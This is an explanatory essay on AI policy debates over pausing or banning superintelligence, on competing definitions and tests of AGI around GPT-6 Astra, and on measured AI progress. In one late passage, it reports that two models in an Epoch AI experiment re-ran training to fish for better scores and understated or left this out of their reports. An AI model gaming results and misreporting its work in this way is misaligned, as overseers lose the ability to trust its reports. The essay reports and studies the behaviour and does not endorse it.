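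The bill's sponsors argue that they are only holding AI companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

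Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, opposes a permanent ban by one country, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he says he would accept a new AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years. The Sanders-Casar bill is very unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, when it would lapse. Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it.

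### Would waiting work, and what would it cost?

The most common reply is that if careful developers stop, others will build AGI anyway. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The American lead over China is rarely more than a year, so the United States could easily lose it by pausing alone for two years.

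Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody wins a race to build something that no one can control. They propose a treaty under which inspectors would monitor any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and governments would be ready to destroy illegal data centres by force. China's leaders would have the same reason to sign as America's, since they too would lose their country if anyone built an AI that couldn't be controlled. But the treaty would work only if both governments believed in the danger, and Trump's speech suggests that the American government doesn't.

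China may also be racing less than Americans assume. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol where about 80 officials and experts discussed this. Participants warned against treating the competition as a simple race, because China was putting more emphasis on spreading AI through its existing industries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, paid for the meeting, and China's priorities may have changed. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but far short of a treaty. An American pause before any treaty, which Sanders and Casar want, remains the hardest kind of pause to defend against this objection.

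Delay could also lead to many deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Around 60 million people die every year. If AGI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 15 million more deaths, or about 0.2% of everyone alive. But a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points, even counting only people now alive.

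In AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a permanent, severe loss of control. If the whole 5% were a risk of extinction, a year's delay would need to remove only about one twenty-fifth of it to be worthwhile. The case for delay therefore holds even under a very high estimate of the losses from waiting, provided that people use the time well and don't leave the field to someone more reckless. Supporters of limited systems can add that tools such as AlphaFold would keep helping medicine in the meantime.

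Another objection is that governments could not check whether everyone was complying. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could plausibly enforce a cap on compute for some years. Checking how a company uses a model is harder. From outside, a model that writes code for a shopping site looks much like one that writes code for its own successor. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees. That might work within the United States, but the United States and China would hardly let each other's evaluators into their laboratories. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

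Finally, safety rules might protect the companies that are already ahead. If every frontier model needed months of testing, OpenAI and Anthropic could afford the expense more easily than a new competitor. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, rejects the suspicion of hidden motives, writing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but rules written by sincere people can still shut out their competitors.

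Amodei's plan reduces the problem by exempting companies far from the frontier, but a new company would face the full cost just as it began to catch up. The objection is much weaker against a ban on AGI, which would hurt the leading companies most because they have invested the most in building it.

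## Whether general intelligence is a goal that can be tested

Nobody can ban AGI, or know that they have built it, without a test for whether a system qualifies. People often use the term for different things without noticing, which is why critics call it too vague to be a goal. Agreeing on what to measure would solve this problem. OpenAI put one definition in its Charter and another in a contract with Microsoft, and outside researchers have proposed more exact ones.

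### Paid work, percentiles and test scores

To apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter, someone would have to compare a system with workers at each kind of paid work and add up the results. The Charter does not specify how to measure "most". In an economy with 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each, a system that beats people at all the office work and none of the manual work covers 40% of the jobs but 69% of the wages. That system would meet the definition of AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not by number of jobs.

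The requirement to "outperform humans" is also ambiguous, because it could mean beating the average worker or the best one. Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this choice explicit in *Position: Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023. They rate performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. They rate generality separately, by the range of non-physical tasks at which a system reaches a given level. The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

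"Competent AGI" therefore means matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They place the Charter's definition two levels higher, at Exceptional, though a reader who took "humans" to mean average workers would place it lower. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI, and their 2025 revision still lists no system as Competent.

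They offer no test, however, and leave open which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. But they also write that a tester can show a system is not AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. A few odd failures could therefore be decisive under the second rule, even though they would not matter under the first.

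*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further and published scores. The paper, whose 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They divided each into narrower abilities and described tasks for them, such as remembering the gist of a story or quickly picking the larger of two numbers. Anyone can give a system these tasks and grade the answers by hand. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

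| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

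The total score can be misleading. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, although it could not retain anything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and recommend reporting all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and to testing each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a simple average. For example, a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

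These objections matter much more for measuring how close a system is to AGI than for deciding whether AGI has arrived, because ten perfect scores give a perfect total under any of these formulas. It is harder to decide whether the ten abilities are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so a system could score 100 and still be unable to do many jobs. They also chose not to measure economic value, arguing that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

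### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on a definition of AGI that measured economic value. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. This fitted the mission because it kept an investor from controlling a technology meant to benefit everyone. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, and the Charter's definition was too loose to settle such a dispute.

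The two companies reportedly agreed in 2023 on the threshold of about $100 billion in profits, which was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full. This was a sensible way to protect an investor, but it was a poor test of intelligence because a narrow system could pass if it sold well enough, and a highly intelligent one would fail if OpenAI gave it away. The companies could also have disagreed about whether the threshold had been met, since the systems needed only the ability to generate the profits, which would have to be forecast.

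In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement, because OpenAI could no longer decide by itself whether it had built AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition and procedure were unchanged.

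Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped both. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause has been removed, and The Decoder also reports its removal. The change made the contract more predictable, but it also meant that when OpenAI's president said a few months later that AGI had arrived, the contract no longer required anyone outside the company to check.

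### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

In August 2026, the month of his interview with Heath (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. This prediction will be hard to check, because outsiders cannot examine an internal system and Altman would decide what to call it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). His opinion sounds sincere, but no test result could refute it because he set no threshold.

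The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". This phrase is looser than the Charter's and does not specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what. The table applies the more exact definitions.

| Definition | What someone would measure | Does Astra meet it? |
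|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | The share of valuable work at which the system outperforms people | Not on the published evidence |
| *Levels of AGI*: "Emerging" | Whether it at least equals an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks | Yes, as ChatGPT already did in 2023 |
| *Levels of AGI*: "Competent" | Whether it matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Possibly, but nobody has agreed on the tasks |
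| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, with full marks in each | Probably not, though there is no published score |
| Microsoft contract | The ability to earn about $100 billion in profit, later subject to an expert panel | Cannot be applied, because the clause has ended |

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures performance on economically valuable work, the kind of work the Charter refers to, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the launch materials contained no GDPval score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work on which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. That is very fast progress, but OpenAI gives no human scores for either test, so the results cannot show that Astra outperforms people. Neither test represents paid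 work as a whole.

The case for "Competent AGI" is stronger than it was in the spring. In April 2026, Todd reviewed the main definitions of AGI in *Do we already have AGI?* and found that no system met any of them. Todd found that models were still worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, simple web navigation, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. The point about web navigation is now largely out of date, since Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, at about 40 minutes a task. OpenAI's launch scores are much less informative about the other weaknesses.

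Most of the doubt about how Astra would score on the Hendrycks scale concerns its memory. By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had posted scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during long jobs and search what it did earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. If Astra is given a story on Monday and correctly answers a question about it on Friday, the answer doesn't show whether Astra learned the story or looked it up, so two honest graders could give it different scores.

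### How outsiders responded

Most independent researchers who commented were unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he was confident there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition or measure was stable enough to support the claim. Astra had scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's benchmark, but the organisation declined to call it AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to do so, according to The Next Web (2026).

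Walsh is probably right about the eight-year-old, but such failures would be weak evidence against general intelligence. A professor who cannot use the office printer is still generally intelligent, and a definition that requires only "most" tasks allows such gaps. Johnson's objection is harder to answer, but it also applies to claims that Astra is not AGI, since nobody can show that without a stable measure.

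Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious than Brockman, posting on 6 September that AGI had arrived and that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a different test, whether AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, but added, "you didn't say forever." Fortune observed at the time that few AI researchers accept that definition, because building such a company might not require the full range of human abilities.

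The consultancy Forrester partly sided with Astra. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses the critics of raising their standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition but then turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint seems fair. Without an agreed list of tasks, though, Forrester's own verdict is only a reasonable guess.

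Altman has played down the question. Shortly before Brockman's announcement, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast and said it was "sort of" here, or at least close, according to Information Age. He had already said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". This view is sensible if generality is a matter of degree, but it is awkward for the head of a company whose mission statement is about AGI and whose Charter promises to help a rival that comes close to building it.

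### The argument in *Nature*

Some academics think AI reached general intelligence before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in *Nature* in February. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", and that people resist this conclusion because they make unfair comparisons and judge everything by human standards.

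The news digest Briefly quotes some of their evidence. In a Turing test, a person exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and judges whether it is human. In March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the actual humans. Language models have also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed.

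The Turing test is the weakest item on this list. Morris and colleagues had already rejected it as a test of AGI because it often measures mainly how easy people are to fool. The other achievements are impressive, but a list of successes gives little information about failures, and a fair test of generality would have to count both.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Language models plainly have general intelligence in an ordinary sense, because they handle many kinds of problem, but this does not mean they can do most of the work people do. Another objection is that behaviour alone is a poor basis for comparing people with language models, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text, whereas nobody fully understands how human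 minds produce intelligence. That objection is relevant to whether models understand what they write, but it has little bearing on OpenAI's Charter, under which only the work a system can do matters.

So Chen and colleagues can be right about general intelligence while Astra still falls short of the Charter's AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reached a similar result by testing one claim against several definitions. The claim was that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance could support it. Definitions like those of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet did not, and the economic one left the question open without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual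 verdicts may be out of date. But the exercise shows that small differences in wording matter a lot, since "many" tasks is a far lower bar than "most".

### What a usable test would need

A tester would have to fix the tasks before seeing the results. Otherwise supporters can cite success at the mathematics olympiad, critics can cite failure at things an eight-year-old can do, and neither side has to concede. To test the Charter's definition, the tester could start with a list of ordinary jobs, as Nilsson's employment test suggests, then draw jobs at random, in proportion to the wages paid for them, and take several typical assignments from each. Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark that gains new tasks over time, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. To do this and still fix the tasks in advance, testers could keep each year's tasks secret and unchanged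 until the results were in, then replace them. New tasks would also make it harder for developers to train on the answers.

The test also needs a comparison group. The median adult cannot translate Finnish, so almost any translation program beats the general public, but beating professional translators is much harder. The tester must also decide what tools the people and the AI system may use. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing AI with people as they normally work, so a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. Tools can also change the AI system's score. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% without them. It could be fair to test either version, but the tester has to specify which one.

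Reliability needs its own score, because an employer cares whether a system will get the next job right, not whether it can succeed once. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks with one try each and 99.2% when any success in up to four tries counted. OpenAI's launch page does not include the share of tasks that Astra solved on all four tries. If Astra had the same 88% chance on every attempt at every task, that share would be 0.88⁴, or about 60%, but it would be higher if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. So the same model could plausibly score 60%, 88% or 99% depending on how the tester counts repeated tries.

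Finally, someone without a stake in the answer should run the test. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting, which an outside tester might not do. It also has a lot to gain from a favourable result. Information Age puts the company's value at more than $852 billion and notes its plans for a stock-market listing, and Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Critics who have bet against AGI are not neutral either. Aguilera Briones says a government should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from the result, who certifies it and who may change it. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 would have met part of this standard, and OpenAI could set up another without Microsoft.

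The field can do all of this, since it has run contests with hidden test data for decades. AGI can therefore be defined clearly enough to serve as a goal, but OpenAI has not done so. Its president relies on personal belief, its chief executive calls the term irrelevant, and the Charter's definition still has no agreed test. Todd would rather drop the word and name particular milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research. OpenAI has partly done this by setting a goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, which outsiders could check far more easily than its mission.

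## Whether progress since 2018 bears out OpenAI's argument

Ilya Sutskever said in November 2018 that near-term AGI was a serious possibility, but he gave no date or probability, so no later event could strictly refute him. OpenAI's reasons are easier to check. It listed unsupervised learning, robust classification, reasoning, and abstraction as problems that deep learning had not solved. It expected compute to keep growing quickly for at least five years. It also thought a learning method that worked for vision, speech, and games might eventually produce a general system.

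### The four open problems

Researchers made the earliest progress on unsupervised learning, because language models can learn from ordinary text without labels. OpenAI published an evaluation of models trained on computer code in July 2021, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 achieved human-level results on various professional and academic benchmarks but was still less capable than people "in many real-world scenarios". These models also resolved the main doubt about the 2018 argument, since one trained system could now do jobs that had needed many separate systems. They still learn from far more text than anyone could read, and robots have so far learned only simple skills from unlabelled video.

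Robust classification has improved less. The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026). It tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text.

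The questions were based on earlier failures, so the models would probably do better on a random set of easy questions. But Greg Brockman's 2018 example, a patch designed to make a car misread a stop sign, was a harder test than any small variation, because a system can cope well with ordinary variation and still fail against someone looking for its weak points.

Reasoning has changed the most. In February 2022 OpenAI had a program that could prove some high-school olympiad problems. In September 2024 it released o1, the first reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, as Todd records. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier.

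Models have now solved all three versions of the ARC abstraction puzzles, at least when they can keep their earlier reasoning. Astra's success at unfamiliar games comes close to the milestone that the sceptical essay *Thoughts on short timelines* set in 2018. But models have a much weaker record at finding useful new rules, which is harder than recognising a rule that someone else invented.

### Compute after 2018

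In the years before Sutskever's talk, the compute used in the largest experiments doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year. Growth has slowed since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the doubling time for leading language models at 5.2 months since 2020, or about fivefold growth a year. Over five years, the earlier rate would multiply compute by about 200,000 and the later rate by about 3,000. Brockman was right that compute would keep growing quickly, though not at the same rate, if that is what he meant.

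Progress can also be checked against Ryan Carey's middle estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, 7 million petaflop/s-days. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is for Grok 4, a language model from 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is close to Carey's figure, but it came several years later than the 2018 trend implied. Grok 4 did not meet any of the main definitions of AGI, so this much compute was not enough with the methods of 2025.

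Cost seems to be the main reason for the slower growth, as Carey expected. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives roughly the fivefold growth in compute.

Developers have also trained models for longer, with training time growing about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to stop growing at about nine months, around 2027, because longer runs make little economic sense. Without that increase, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and Epoch AI expects the overall trends to continue through 2030.

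### What else made models better

Progress sped up while growth in compute slowed, which suggests that compute was not the only cause. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Reasoning models also use compute, both in training and when they answer, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the new method from that of the extra compute. The gain may also be narrower than the index suggests. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress is uneven even within those two fields. Astra set a record on the index's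 mathematics benchmarks but was behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Giving models tools and running them in groups improved results further. A model that can run code can test its guesses, and one that can search its notes can work longer without losing track of the task. Developers also run many copies of a model at once, as agents that divide up a problem and check each other's work. OpenAI's most famous result so far came from a very large group of these agents.

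### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For more than a century, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that was 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person working full-time about 440 years.

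The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November the two mathematicians released their own proof that a flow can blow up without any outside force. They had a great deal of help from AI in making it.

If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea, and the result is weaker evidence that AI can think of new approaches. But it was one of many successes. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a major conjecture in geometry, solving an 80-year-old problem. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

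Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. A computer can check each finished proof, so it matters little if thousands of agents try bad ideas. A hospital manager who wants to know whether a new rota will work has no such check, and cannot have nurses work 10,000 different rotas to find out.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress in units that are closer to ordinary work. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours is

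1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 40 and *k* = 1, the model has a 50% chance at a 40-hour task, 80% at a 10-hour task and 95% at a two-hour task.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of the likely range. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

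METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra's upper figure of 40 hours was therefore about right, and the central forecast was too low.

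The tasks used to measure horizons are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a horizon of a week does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the tasks to work given to a new hire or a freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project. An experienced employee would often need much less time. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

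Results on the new open-ended tasks confirm this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Their designs are improving too, with METR rating the best from newer models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But nobody can yet fit a reliable trend to such judgements.

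### AI doing AI research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's measurements, agents working for its own researchers were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work by mid-August for every day that a person worked. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

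A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones:

| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, March 2026 | 13% |
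| Tasks of 4–8 hours, October 2026 | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems, August to October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models, August to October | 25% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give their agents, so the figures do not isolate the improvement in the models. Researchers who trust their agents more may assign harder work, which would hide some of the progress. They may also have learned which jobs agents do well, and assigning more of those would exaggerate the progress.

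Astra succeeds about half the time at week-long tasks on METR's scale, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks from real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the two kinds of measurement at a success rate of 80%. He found that benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap arises because OpenAI counts a task as failed if the agent needed one hint. OpenAI's figure is still more useful for deciding what to delegate.

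The forecast depends most on whether all this help makes AI itself improve faster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated that question inside Anthropic, with access to confidential information. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

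Outsiders can do little to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public data is more mixed. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including a chess program and methods for training small networks. None showed a clear acceleration, but discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities did.

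Epoch AI tested directly whether models can invent a training method. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the results as underwhelming. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and the figure was 15% at equal running time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

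Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check everything they did, which would use up much of the time they saved. Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not match it, so the agents had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

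This is one task, and the standard was high. Owen and Bye compared the models with a successful paper, which most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched either. But other tests point the same way. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents run training experiments without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. In a Princeton project described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who knew the questions best rejected both. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" take over that work.

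### The economy

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so economic data should eventually show whether AI is doing most of that work. So far there is very little sign of it. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but that figure measures spending on AI rather than the gains from using it.

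Businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the lack of a clear gain is weak evidence about what models can do. It is much stronger evidence that no AI system yet does most of the economy's work. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, a very large sum for two young companies but less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output.

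### Who forecast well

Todd's review of recent forecasts, from October 2026, makes it possible to compare what people expected with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
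| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most others on the forecasting panel, but still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, also did well, because events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

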